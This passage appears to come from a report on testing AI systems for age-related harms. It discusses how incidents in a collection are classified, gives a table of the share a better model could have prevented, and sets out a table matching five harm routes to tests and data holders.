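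Their examples show the difficulty. They class the fake nudes in Almendralejo as malicious use, but say the decisive control was the limit on what the image generator would produce. Anyone could have tested that by asking it to undress someone in a photograph. The makers of a "nudification" app already know what it does, but the makers of a general tool like Grok might need the test. They class the Baltimore case as a technical failure, but say its severity came from the response to the alert.

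The share of incidents that a better model could have prevented depends heavily on which failures one counts:

| Failures counted as preventable by a better model | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Technical failures only | 196 | 15% |
| Also malicious use, and designs that encourage over-reliance or seem human | 570 | 43% |
| Also violations of contextual norms | 968 | 73% |

None of these is a good estimate, because a better model would prevent only some of the incidents in each group. But the range is too wide for the coding to settle the question.

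The collection also omits faults that developers found in testing and fixed before release, because those faults never caused an incident. Even if model tests prevented most potential harm to children, the remaining incidents would mostly be ones the tests couldn't catch. Nor does the collection record which systems had been through a child-safety test, so it can't show how many would have passed.

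KIDBench's results suggest a partial answer to the dispute. Whoever deploys a chatbot decides whether to tell it that the user is a child, so leaving that out is a deployment failure, but a test of the model can measure how much worse its answers become without that information. Jiao and colleagues' argument is strongest for tests that score one reply at a time, and for harms that depend on what a school, company or parent does after the software has finished.

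### Matching tests to the five routes

Organizations that hold the data are often best placed to run a test. The UK's welfare department could find an age disparity in its fraud model because it had claimants' ages, and NIST can compare face recognition errors by age because it has photographs of people of known ages. For each route, the table gives a test that could reveal the harm.

| Route | Test that could reveal it | Data needed | Who holds the data |
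|---|---|---|---|
| Direct use of age | Submit two applications that differ only in birth date, or inspect the rules | Access to the live system, or its settings | Employer and vendor, though an applicant can try the paired test |
| Age proxy | Compare pass rates by age band at the real cut-off, and vary career dates on test résumés | Applicants' ages, scores and outcomes | Employers and vendors hold scores and outcomes; often nobody has the ages |
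| Unequal error | Compare error rates by age band | Images, recordings or scans with known ages and correct answers | Vendors, hospitals and public testers such as NIST |
| Age-blind design | Simulate long conversations with a child or a confused older person, with age stated, hinted at and hidden | The finished product, including its memory and filters, and real transcripts for comparison | The company, though outsiders can test a public product |
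| Age-concentrated exposure | Run a drill of the whole procedure, then follow up what happens to people | Alerts, staff decisions, appeals and later outcomes | The school, insurer or government agency using the system |
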